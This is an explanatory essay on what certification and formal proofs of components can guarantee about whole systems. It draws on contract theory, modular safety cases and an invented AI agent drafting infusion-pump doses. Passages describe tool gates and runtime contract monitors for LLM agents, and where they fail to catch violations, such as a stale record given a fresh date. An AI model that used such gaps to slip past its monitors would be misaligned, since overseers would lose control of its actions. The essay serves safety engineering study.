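# What a certified AI component can guarantee about the system that contains it

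## What it means to certify one part of a system

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety-critical system is one whose failure could cause loss of life, serious damage to property or damage to the environment. Aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and much hospital equipment qualify. Hardly any of these systems come from a single maker. An airliner's flight computers, engines and radios, for example, come from different companies. Each is a component, meaning a part of a system, in hardware or software, that someone builds or assesses separately. The integrator is the organisation that assembles the components into the system people use. For an airliner, it is a company such as Boeing or Airbus. For a ward full of networked equipment, it may be the hospital itself, whether or not anyone there sees the hospital as an integrator.

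Certification is a formal judgement, by an authorised or independent body, that something meets a stated standard. Rushby (2011) writes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that its purpose is to assure society that putting a system into use "does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm". The evidence may concern the product, such as test results, or the way its makers worked. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that software meets a written specification. It is narrower than certification but stronger within its bounds, because the proof covers every input that the specification describes, whereas tests cover only some.

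Neither a certificate nor a proof holds unconditionally. A proof about a program usually assumes that the processor executes instructions correctly, and a pump's certificate may assume a steady power supply and trained staff. These conditions are called assumptions of use, and the surrounding system must meet them for a component's certificate or proof to hold. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it guarantees if those needs are met. Partial assurance is confidence that covers some components or some properties, but not the whole system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It has to build on partial assurance.

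### Reliability and safety

A component is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification calls for. Whether it is safe depends on what surrounds it. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software in dangerous machinery for nearly forty years, uses a gun as an example in a column for Communications of the ACM. A gun that works as designed is both reliable and safe when someone fires it in a large deserted area, pointing it away from themselves. The same gun fired in a crowded mall is just as reliable, but it may kill someone.

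The hazard changed between the desert and the mall. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some foreseeable circumstances. Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* defines it more strictly as a state that will lead to a loss when combined with the worst conditions in the environment. Under either definition, a hazard can exist without an accident. A pump running at twice the right rate is a hazard even if a nurse notices within a minute.

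A component can have hazards of its own, such as a valve with edges sharp enough to cut a mechanic, but those edges have no bearing on whether the valve helps to release radiation from a reactor. To learn that, an engineer has to start from the release and work down to the valve. Leveson argues in the Communications of the ACM column that nobody can conclude a system is safe by showing that each part is safe in isolation. Measuring the reliability of the whole system does not establish its safety either, because a chemical plant can make its product without interruption for years while poisoning the river.

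Components that are all working can still interact in ways that cause accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) make this point in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, where they criticize an influential theory of industrial accidents for concentrating on failures. Rushby explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft or engines because experience has shown that many dangerous situations arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. In one incident, the slats on the front of the wings, which give extra lift, retracted during takeoff because of false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched.

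When the parts work and the system still does harm, the fault usually lies in the requirements the parts were given. Leveson reports having seen hundreds of software-related accidents, none caused by code that failed to implement correct, complete and safe requirements. Rushby likewise finds that essentially all failures in flight software trace to improper requirements. He distinguishes correct software, which matches its written requirements, from "perfect" software, which would never suffer a safety failure because it matches the requirements that should have been written. A fuel-management program can pump fuel between tanks exactly as required and still be imperfect if this unbalances the aircraft or starves an engine.

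Leveson concludes from this that formal proof would have prevented none of the accidents in question, because a proof can show only that two formal models agree, and no complete mathematical model exists of a complex physical process. That seems right about those accidents but too hasty a judgment of formal verification in general. Coding errors are a rare cause of accidents partly because the industries in these cases spend heavily on removing them before anything flies. Rushby credits the aviation software guideline DO-178B with apparent success at this, though at great cost. Rushby also sees formal methods as useful for checking the requirements themselves for dangerous cases, and for verifying small monitors that watch a larger system and raise an alarm when that system breaks a safety rule. Leveson's argument doesn't address these uses. Both agree that a proof is only as good as the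 specification behind it.

### How an AI agent comes to depend on other people's software

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools. NIST, the US standards agency, describes such a system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. So an agent is already an assembly of components before anyone installs it in a hospital or a factory.

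The model outputs only text (or other data). A tool call is a request from the agent to run a program or use a service. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own" and describes the steps. A developer first gives the model a list of tools, each with a description and a required input format. When the model's output contains a request in that format, software outside the model extracts the inputs, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues from the longer text and may make another request. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops the process.

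Because other software stands between the request and the action, an integrator can put a check there. A tool gate is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call according to written rules. A sandbox limits which files, networks and devices a program can reach. Gates suit people who want proofs, since a few rules about numbers are far easier to verify than a language model. But a gate can stop only the calls that pass through it. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and normally feeds the result to the model before the customer's software receives anything, so a gate in that software would be too late to block the search.

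Under the same arrangement, the model receives a tool's description and result, but not the code that produced the result. If a database returns a dose without a date, the model cannot distinguish this morning's figure from last year's.

Much of what an agent relies on is an external service, meaning a program that a component depends on but that someone else runs and the integrator has not verified. The model is often one, since many companies access it over the internet and do not run it themselves. Other examples are databases, search engines and tools supplied by outside companies. Developers have a practical reason to rely on these services. When NIST launched a standards initiative for agents in February 2026, it observed that agents' practical usefulness is constrained by how well they can interact with external systems and internal data.

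*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an outage or a decline in quality in one model family could affect many products at once. Control was also divided among companies. One may supply the model, another the software for building agents, and a third, the customer, the instructions and the place of use. The survey found that every developer had only limited control over interactions with external tools. It relied mostly on public documents and excluded agents built for a single field, so its findings show how common this pattern is among general-purpose products, but not whether it holds for specialised agents such as medical ones.

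Of those 30 agents, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools. Under its specification, developers should treat a tool's description of its behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, and should get the user's consent before any tool runs. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, which leaves enforcement to each developer. The July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but connecting an agent to a stranger's tool has clearly become routine.

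There is still no agreement on what the supplier of a component should tell the builder who depends on it. One question in NIST's request was which documentation from developers of models and associated components would help downstream companies assess and manage security risks.

### An invented example: the infusion pump

This example and its numbers are invented. A hospital uses an AI agent to draft settings for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. The agent reads the patient's record and looks up the drug in a database that another company runs and nobody at the hospital has verified. It then sends a proposed rate to the pump through a tool gate. The gate's developers have proved that the gate never passes a rate above 20 units an hour for this drug. The pump is certified to deliver the rate it receives, within a small tolerance.

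Last month the drug's manufacturer halved the recommended rate for people with weak kidneys, but the database still holds the old rate. The agent looks up the drug for a patient with weak kidneys, receives the old rate and drafts a request for 18 units an hour. Anything above 10 is dangerous for this patient. The gate passes the request because 18 is below the limit of 20. A nurse sees a rate that is ordinary for the drug and presses start, and the pump delivers exactly 18 units an hour.

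Every certified or verified part has met its specification. The gate is proven to pass a rate *d* only if *d* ≤ *L*, where *L* is the fixed limit of 20. Safety requires *d* ≤ *s*, where *s* is the highest safe rate for the particular patient. The theorem therefore implies safety only if *L* ≤ *s* for every possible patient. Here *s* is 10, so the gate passes every rate above 10 and up to 20, all of which are hazardous.

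If the hospital lowered *L* to 10, it could not treat the patients who need 19. Real hospitals face the same choice. Smart pumps already store a table of dose limits, called a drug library, and *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* describes the software that alerts staff when they program a dose outside those limits. In *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026), a panel of hospital pharmacists and informatics specialists notes that hospitals often set the limits broadly, to reduce alarms and cover the widest range of patients, which leaves room for overtreatment within the limits. The panel says narrower limits for most patients might help with insulin, heparin and opioids. A gate that looked up a separate limit for each patient would close much of the gap, but the proof would also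 have to assume that the lookup was correct.

Stale data also occur in real hospitals. In *Unintended Patient Safety Risks*, Hsu, Delaurentis and colleagues (2019) examined two years of infusion logs from three hospitals in one health system. After each new version of the drug library was released, it took at least six days to reach half the pumps and 15 days or more to reach 80 percent. In every hospital, staff programmed at least 16 percent of infusions against an outdated library. The researchers found two cases, one with the sedative propofol and one with potassium chloride, in which the current limits would have triggered an alert and the old ones did not. They describe potential harm, not injuries. In these cases the safety limit inside the pump was out of date, which is arguably worse than the invented case, where the pump had the limit the hospital intended.

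That health system was not unusual. *Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays* (2018) found delays in 11 of 12 health systems, with medians ranging from 22 to 192 days and a longest delay of 661 days. In *Optimizing the Smart Pump Drug Library Update Process*, Olson and Bouchard (2024) describe how they improved the rate at which pumps at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals took up new libraries, but still found it hard to update the whole fleet in time.

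The agent is the speculative part. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, warns that language-model agents are entering safety-critical settings before the theory to support them exists. In March 2026, Mamdani and colleagues knew of no AI algorithm in any smart pump, so hospital infusion pumps were apparently not yet among those settings.

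One prototype that comes close is the insulin controller in Sarkar (2026), *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, in which a language model proposes doses and a layer of fixed rules checks them. The layer trims any dose that would push the insulin active in the body above a cap set for the patient, and it blocks extra insulin when blood sugar is low and falling fast. Among ten simulated adults, the better version of the controller kept blood sugar in the target range 73.5 percent of the time, against 69.8 percent for a conventional method. Yet its rate of catastrophic events, meaning blood sugar below 40 or above 600 milligrams per decilitre, was 1.6 percent against 0.35 percent, though the conventional method had the advantage of meal information. The evidence is thin, since the study was run in a simulator, has a single author, and includes a results table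 whose note calls the data "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics". Still, even if the software enforces the cap perfectly, a cap on insulin cannot prevent blood sugar from rising too high when the patient gets too little insulin.

In the hypothetical ward, the pump's manufacturer has a certificate and the gate's developers have a proof. The database company never promised the hospital that its figures were current. The hospital chose the parts and connected them. What do the certificate and the proof justify believing about the whole system, and who is responsible for a hazard that no single part contained?

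## What can be proved about a whole from proofs about its parts

A proof about one part can support a conclusion about the whole only if someone also writes down what the part needs from everything around it. Assume-guarantee contracts record these needs in a form that people can calculate with. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to software engineering, where programmers specify one condition that must hold before a piece of code runs and another that will hold afterwards. Engineers later extended the idea to cars, aircraft and other machines in which software controls something physical.

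### How contracts combine

The mathematics starts with the set of all conceivable behaviours. A behaviour is one complete history of whatever matters about the system. For the hospital, it might list the rate in the database, the rate the agent requests and the rate the pump delivers. A component is the set of behaviours it allows, and a property is the set of behaviours that have it. Connecting two components gives the intersection of their sets, which contains only the behaviours that both allow.

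A contract is a pair of properties, *C* = (*A*, *G*), where *A* is the assumption and *G* the guarantee. A component *M* satisfies the contract if every behaviour of *M* that lies in *A* also lies in *G*:

*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

An equivalent condition is *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*, where ¬*A* is everything outside *A*. The component may therefore do anything outside *A*. If a pump's contract assumes ordinary mains voltage, the pump still satisfies the contract when a power surge makes it run at ten times the set rate. Theorists usually work with the "saturated" form of a contract, in which *G* includes everything outside *A*.

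Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, set out the two rules that matter most here. The rule for replacing a part is called refinement. A contract *C*′ refines *C* if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

*A* ⊆ *A*′ and *G*′ ⊆ *G*

Any component that satisfies *C*′ also satisfies *C*. A hospital can therefore swap in a pump that tolerates a wider range of voltages and delivers the rate more precisely, without redoing the argument for the rest of the system.

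The rule for connecting parts is called composition. Two saturated contracts combine into a contract (*A*, *G*) with

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

The combined guarantee is simply both guarantees together. The combined assumption is less obvious. One might expect the surroundings to have to meet both assumptions in full, but each component is part of the other's surroundings and may supply some of what the other needs, as *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) explains. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, therefore look for the least demanding assumption that suffices, which is the largest set *A* with

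*A* ∩ *G*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ and *A* ∩ *G*₁ ⊆ *A*₂

The surroundings and each component must together provide what the other component needs. For saturated contracts, the formula above is the solution. Its last term covers behaviours in which a component breaks its guarantee, which cannot happen while both components satisfy their contracts.

If two connected components are each proved to satisfy their own contracts, then the pair satisfies the composition of those contracts. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states the rule for any finite number of parts, and *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) gives a computer-checked version of the theory. The composed contract still carries an assumption, and somebody has to show that this contract refines the one the hospital wants.

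### The contracts of the infusion pump

In the invented hospital, *s* is the highest safe rate for the patient and *d* is the rate that the tool gate passes to the pump. Let *b* be the rate in the database, *r* the rate the agent requests and *q* the rate the pump delivers, ignoring its small tolerance. The contracts might look like this:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | Steady power, and *d* ≤ 100 | *q* = *d* |
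| Tool gate | Every request to the pump goes through the gate | *d* ≤ 20, and the gate either passes a request unchanged or blocks it |
| AI agent | *b* ≤ *s* | *r* ≤ *s* |
| Drug database | None | None |
| Whole system, as the hospital wants it | Steady power and correct wiring | *q* ≤ *s* |

The agent's row lists a guarantee, although nobody has proved anything about the language model. Discharging an assumption means showing that something else guarantees it. The gate discharges the pump's assumption that *d* ≤ 100, because it never passes more than 20, and together the gate and the pump guarantee *q* ≤ 20. Adding the agent's guarantee gives *q* ≤ *s*, which is what the hospital wants. But this relies on the assumption that *b* ≤ *s*, which nobody discharges, since the database company guarantees nothing.

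For the patient with weak kidneys, *s* is 10 and *b* is 18. The agent's assumption is false, so its contract permits any request, including 18. Every row of the table except the last holds.

An engineer can also work backwards to find what a missing part would have to do. Incer and colleagues call this operation the quotient. If *C* = (*A*, *G*) is the contract for the whole and *C*′ = (*A*′, *G*′) covers the parts already in place, the least demanding contract for the missing part is

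*C* / *C*′ = (*A* ∩ *G*′, (*G* ∩ *A*′) ∪ ¬(*A* ∩ *G*′))

The missing part may assume that the existing parts work. It must ensure that their assumptions hold and that the whole meets its goal. With the gate and the pump in place, it must never request a rate above *s* but no higher than 20. A request for 500 is harmless because the gate blocks it, but the gate lets through a request for 18, which does harm if *s* is below 18. The operation is fairly new for contracts of this kind, and Benveniste and colleagues still listed it as nonexistent in 2015.

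### When two parts rely on each other

Suppose each of two programs guarantees a correct output if the other's output is correct. These guarantees don't prove that both outputs are correct. If both are wrong, each program's assumption is false, so both guarantees still hold.

The composition formula avoids this error. In saturated form, each guarantee becomes "this program's output is correct or the other's is wrong", so both guarantees hold when the outputs are both correct or both wrong. The formula then gives a combined assumption that at least one output is correct. This assumes that the surroundings keep both programs from being wrong together, which somebody has to establish by other means.

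When two programs' guarantees depend on each other, a proof can often use the order of events. If both programs start correctly and each reacts only to what the other has already done, neither can be the first to violate its guarantee. This argument fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. For example, two programs that each guarantee to reply after hearing from the other can both satisfy their contracts by staying silent forever.

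The problem occurs in real aircraft electronics. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, mentions the Time-Triggered Architecture, a communication system for safety-critical computers. Engineers verify its clock-synchronisation method using assumptions about the method that tracks group membership, and vice versa. Rushby calls such reasoning "potentially unsound" and cites a rule by Kenneth McMillan, which Rushby had verified with a theorem prover, that avoids the error. Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton (2010), in *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress*, give another condition under which circular reasoning is valid and apply it to a network protocol that has to avoid bad states and keep making progress. Circular arguments can therefore be sound, but an integrator does not prove that one is sound just by matching each supplier's assumptions to the other's guarantees.

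### Why regulators certified whole aircraft

When Rushby wrote, regulators had no established way to certify an aeroplane's software components separately. Manufacturers had reason to want one, because newer designs ran functions such as the autopilot on shared hardware instead of the traditional separate computers. A supplier that could certify a reusable component once would also avoid repeating much of the work for every aircraft.

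Rushby concludes that separate certification is infeasible in its most general form. Engineers define interfaces for normal operation, but much of certification concerns failures. Concorde's tyres, for example, normally affected the rest of the aircraft through the wheels and through the heat they gave off after the undercarriage retracted. A disintegrating tyre could also pierce the fuel tanks in the wings, a hazard that would not appear in a description of the normal interface. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on another aircraft, so engineers have to examine it on each aircraft to find out.

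The task is easier for two programs in one known aircraft. Rushby's example is an engine controller and the controller of a thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft. An engineer can show that each program is safe in that aircraft given assumptions about the other, and then show that the assumptions are true. Ordinary contracts are too weak for this, because a certifier also has to know what the reverser's controller will do after the engine controller has failed. The reverser's controller may use the engine controller's sensor data, but it has to check that the data are intact and recent, and do something safe if they are not. The engineer may still have to assume that the engine does not run out of control, but the engine controller's certification has to establish that anyway.

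Rushby therefore divides contracts into normal and abnormal levels. Level 0 is the normal guarantee, and higher levels are weaker. Faults inside a component have severity levels on the same scale. The condition to prove is that a component with internal faults of severity *i* delivers a guarantee of level *i* or better if every component it interacts with does.

The condition prevents what Rushby calls a "domino effect". Suppose a fault drops the engine controller to level 1, and the reverser, now receiving worse data, also drops to level 1. If the reverser's weaker output could then drop the engine controller to level 2, the two might continue to degrade each other indefinitely. Rushby's condition keeps both at level 1.

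The argument also requires that a failed program can harm others only by sending bad data or doing its own job badly. Partitioning keeps a faulty program from harming others in other ways, such as overwriting their memory or blocking their messages. It is closely related to what security researchers call noninterference. It has to be enforced from outside the programs, because a failed program may not stay within its boundaries. Separate computers once provided partitioning, but on shared hardware the communication system provides it, and that system needs its own certificate, valid for stated kinds and numbers of faults.

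Rushby's principle is that no component should control another's progress. An engineer might have a sender wait for an acknowledgement to make a data exchange more dependable, but if the receiver has failed, the sender waits forever, so the receiver's failure stops the sender too. An AI agent that waits for the result of each tool call violates the principle unless the surrounding software sets a time limit.

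Partitioning separates computations, but not the physical things they act on. An engine at high power and a reverser that opens at the wrong moment affect each other through the aircraft, however well the hardware separates their programs. Two infusion pumps with no cable between them can interact through the patient, since two drugs that are safe alone may be dangerous together. This is one reason Rushby includes the particular aircraft in the argument for each program. Rushby warns that even then, the method is impractical if components depend on one another in strong or complex ways.

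### Spera's theorem about combined capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) argues that checking AI agents individually cannot establish that they are safe together. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and the paper discloses a provisional patent on its methods, so Spera has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

The model consists of capabilities and rules. Under each rule, anyone who has all the capabilities in a set *S* also gains those in a set *T*. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is *A* plus everything gained by applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. Some capabilities are forbidden, and Spera counts a set as safe if its closure contains none of them.

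The counterexample needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*, which is forbidden. In a hospital, *u*₁ might be reading patient records, *u*₂ sending email to outside addresses, and *f* leaking records. An agent with only *u*₁ is safe because cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, and an agent with only *u*₂ is safe for the same reason. Together they have {*u*₁, *u*₂}, whose closure includes *f*. This could not happen if every rule had a single precondition, because one of the agents could then reach each capability alone that the pair could reach together.

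The theorem is correct, but the mathematics is old, as Spera acknowledges. Logicians already knew the same fact about systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into harmful ones. Spera claims that applying the theorem to AI agents is new, as are the methods built on it.

The theorem also rules out less than the title suggests. Spera's test of a single agent covers only what that agent can do alone and makes no assumptions about anyone else. Written as a contract, the result for the records agent would be that no records leak if nobody who receives its output can send email outside. The email agent violates that assumption, so the integrator can discover that the contracts are incompatible before connecting anything. A certificate can support a conclusion about the combination only if it includes the right assumptions.

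Spera's remedy is a joint check. The integrator lists in advance every minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one is removed, and then checks whether a proposed group of agents covers one of them. Spera states that deciding whether a given set belongs on this list is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is known. This is mistaken, because under the paper's definitions one can decide it quickly by computing the closure of the set and then the closure with each capability removed in turn. The full list may be impractically long, but the integrator can check one planned combination without it by computing a single closure.

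To see how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6 percent contained a conjunctive dependency, a step that needs two or more earlier results at once. The rate was 47.4 percent in the first benchmark, where an automated rule identified the dependencies and human annotators checked a 10 percent sample, and 36.5 percent in the second. Planned replications on two more datasets are listed as "pending". Most conjunctive steps are presumably harmless, like the one in the paper's travel example, where finding the best price requires both a flight search and a hotel search. The 42.6 percent figure is evidence that looking at tools one at a time misses much of how agents use them. It does not measure how often safe agents become dangerous together, and Spera does not claim that any safety incident occurred.

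### Leveson's argument and the reply from contract theory

Leveson's objection is broader than Spera's because it concerns where safety requirements come from. In the 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*, which *System safety engineering* (2014) discusses, Leveson argues that safety depends on what surrounds a component, so engineers must control it at the level of the system.

This view grew out of experience with missiles. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), when American engineers were developing the Atlas and Titan in the 1950s, each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and nobody was specifically responsible for system safety. The invented hospital divides work in much the same way. According to the trade magazine Control, Leveson's alternative is to treat safety as a problem of control rather than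 failure. An engineer would ask what keeps the whole system within safe limits before asking which part might break.

Contract theorists accept much of the diagnosis, but reply that a contract describes exactly the interactions between components that concern Leveson. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste and colleagues argue that designers routinely rely on hidden assumptions about other people's parts, and that ordinary interface descriptions often contain too little information for anyone to build a safe counterpart. Specifications given to suppliers may omit how and how often the surrounding parts fail, and how they interfere through shared resources. Writing these assumptions down makes it possible to assign responsibility for each one. The integrator can also start with a contract for the whole system and divide it among the suppliers, so the requirements on each part come from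 the whole, as Leveson wants.

Whether anyone can write an adequate contract for the whole remains in dispute. The algebra finds gaps only between statements that people have written down. If the hospital had stated its goal as *q* ≤ 20, the gate and the pump would have met it and the algebra would have found no gap. Someone who knows that weak kidneys change the safe dose has to add the variable *s*. Leveson is right that proofs about components cannot supply that knowledge. But once the hospital has written *q* ≤ *s*, the contracts show that the missing guarantee concerns the database, which tests of each part's reliability would not have shown.

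*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) arranges components in a hierarchy that checks their combinations as well as each component. Each component has a condition that its state must always meet, and it votes on proposed changes. A parent allows a joint step only if all its immediate children agree and the parent's own conditions on the combination hold. Gopinath proves in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, that the whole hierarchy stays within its top-level specification if the components and the connecting parents meet their local obligations. In Spera's counterexample, such a parent could block one agent's records from reaching the other's outgoing email, even if each agent voted for its own step.

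Gopinath stresses that someone must still prove that a real distributed system and its external effects match the model. Gopinath also calls for a second kind of requirement, a list of behaviours that the system must remain able to produce. Without it, a system that refuses every task would pass. For example, a gate that blocks every dose satisfies *q* ≤ *s* but leaves the patient without the drug.

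### Contracts that check an agent as it runs

All of this assumes that somebody can show each part satisfies its contract. Nobody can yet prove a guarantee such as *r* ≤ *s* for a language model, so some researchers check contracts while the agent is running.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes three layers of checks, in which each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. Its example is a robot that a caregiver sends to check on people in three rooms. Before the robot moves, the first layer compares its plan with the instructions and rules, such as not disturbing people during rest periods. The second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act now. It cancels the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The third enforces limits on speed and force during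 movement. The paper argues that no single layer can do all this, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Each guarantee holds only with some probability, and the probability for the whole depends partly on how often the layers fail together.

The paper also points out that any violation of an assumption, however slight, voids the guarantee of an ordinary contract. It proposes "robust contracts", in which a small violation weakens the guarantee at most in proportion. Applying them requires a way to measure the violation. Engineers can measure how far a speed exceeds its limit, but they have no comparable measure of how far one plan's meaning is from another's, so robust contracts for language models are still only a proposal.

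*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a working monitor that treats the agent as the component and its sequence of tool calls as the behaviour. Assumptions concern things the agent does not control, such as tool results, user input and permissions, while guarantees concern the agent's own actions. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A language model may help write the contracts, but the checking uses none, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same verdict.

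In ContrAgent, a contract is in the "fail" state if the agent has irreparably broken its guarantee, and in the "idle" state if the assumption has irreparably failed, because the contract then no longer logically requires anything of the agent. The monitor still blocks events that would permanently violate either the assumption or the guarantee, since letting the agent continue after an assumption fails would be reckless on a hospital ward, for example. It can also withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but this cannot undo what the tool has already done. Depending on the contract, a blocked call may lead to a safer substitute or a request for human help.

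The researchers tested the monitor on SOPBench, in which agents must follow written procedures in seven customer-service settings. Without protection, the agent completed 91 percent of the permitted tasks but respected the rules on only 32 percent of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90 and 98 percent. Putting the rules in the agent's prompt raised compliance on forbidden tasks to 94 percent but reduced completion of permitted ones to 64 percent. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

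In another of their tests, the contracts caught about 75 percent of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the key action had succeeded raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, and the researchers attribute the remaining misses to gaps in what the contracts covered. The monitor can enforce only the requirements that someone has written, as with the hospital's goal.

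A contract like this might have prevented the overdose in the invented hospital if it had included the assumption that every rate from the database carries a recent date. An undated rate would have violated the assumption, and the monitor would have blocked the request. But the monitor can test only the record it receives. If the database company put today's date on the old rate, the record would pass the test and the request for 18 units would go through.

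Guarantees are harder still to prove for several agents working together. Xiao and colleagues leave composing contracts across agents to future work, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* covers only single agents. The first layer of that architecture checks a plan against one authorised person's instructions, and it certifies nothing about the content or intent of a message from another agent.

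## How a safety argument is put together from component arguments

Contracts suit guarantees that people can write as formulas. A hospital also relies on test results, staff training and its pharmacists' judgement, which people can rarely write that way. A safety case can include all of these alongside a proof, provided its authors explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim.

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Regulators moved from prescribing methods to setting goals, on the theory that the people who build and run a system know best how to meet them.

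### Claims, argument, evidence and context

In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) divides a safety case into four elements. The claims are what has to be true for the system to be safe. The evidence comes from tests, analysis and study of the system, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claims. The context is the set of limits within which the argument applies, such as where and for how long people will use the system.

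The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. In the invented hospital, the tool gate's proof is excellent evidence, but the problem becomes clear only when somebody tries to write down why a limit of 20 keeps every patient safe.

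Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in the Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN. Each claim, called a "goal", appears in a rectangle. Solid-headed arrows lead from a goal to the smaller goals that support it, and eventually to the evidence, which GSN calls "solutions". A "strategy" box explains how the smaller goals add up to the larger one, for example by covering each hazard in turn. Hollow-headed arrows attach context, assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal means it has not been supported yet. The current definition is ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021), which a volunteer working group maintains.

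### Kelly's argument modules

Kelly wrote about aircraft whose functions share computers and can move between them. Writing a separate safety case for each arrangement would have lost the flexibility that made the design attractive, and a single case covering every arrangement would have cost too much. Kelly proposed dividing the safety case into modules that match the parts of the system as closely as possible, so that engineers can replace one module without rewriting the rest.

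Each module has a public interface, much as software does. The interface lists the goals the module supports, the evidence it uses and the context it assumes. It also lists any goals that still need support from elsewhere, and all goals, evidence and context that the module borrows from other named modules. Kelly calls a borrowed goal an "away goal". It appears in the borrowing module's diagram, but the argument for it is in another module.

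In Kelly's example, the top module contains the argument that a system is safe because its functions A, B and C are each safe. The claims for A and B are away goals, which means they are argued in other modules. The claim for C has a diamond under it, which marks it as undeveloped. The top-level argument also depends on the three functions being independent, which is another away goal with its own module.

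Authors can keep some of a module's intermediate goals private, but Kelly requires them to publish all of its context and evidence, however deep in the argument they occur. An assumption hidden deep in the argument can be false when the module is reused in a new system, without anyone noticing. Kelly cites the Ariane 5 rocket as a case where such a mismatch had severe effects.

To join two modules, engineers first match goals that need support in one module with goals in the other that provide it. They then check that the two modules' context and evidence are consistent, and that every item one module references in the other exists at the referenced location. If these steps succeed, they write a contract that records the modules, the matched goals, the context and evidence they judged consistent, and the references they resolved. When somebody later replaces a module, the rest of the argument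 stands as long as the new module meets the contract.

Kelly compares this to assume-guarantee reasoning about software, except that people have to judge whether a failure analysis written by one company is consistent with a fault diagram drawn by another, because nobody can calculate it. Kelly admits that this check is "easily stated but in reality hard to satisfy". For instance, a calculation in one module may assume that two parts fail independently, while a system model in another shows that they share a power supply.

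Kelly also says that a modular safety case can deal with the behaviour of the whole system. The arguments for the individual parts don't cover that behaviour, so the integrator has to write further modules about combinations and interactions. Software support for the method is uneven. For example, the GSN drawing tool gsn2x handles modules only partially and omits both their interfaces and the contracts between them, according to its *Standard support* page.

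### A modular case for the infusion pump

A small modular case for the invented hospital might include a test of its agent on 1,000 past orders, in which the agent never requested more than the rate in the database.

| Module and its author | Goal | Evidence | Context or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward (hospital) | No patient receives a rate above the highest safe rate for that patient | The modules below | Some patients have weak kidneys |
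| Pump (manufacturer) | The pump delivers the rate it receives | Certificate | Steady power |
| Tool gate (gate's developers) | The pump never receives a rate above 20 for this drug | Proof | Every request goes through the gate |
| Agent (hospital) | The agent never requests more than the database's rate | Tests on 1,000 past orders | New orders resemble the old ones |
| Database (no author) | The database's rate is safe for the patient | **None: undeveloped goal** | Unknown |
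| Interactions (hospital) | Connecting the parts creates no other way to overdose a patient | Hazard review | The parts stay as reviewed |

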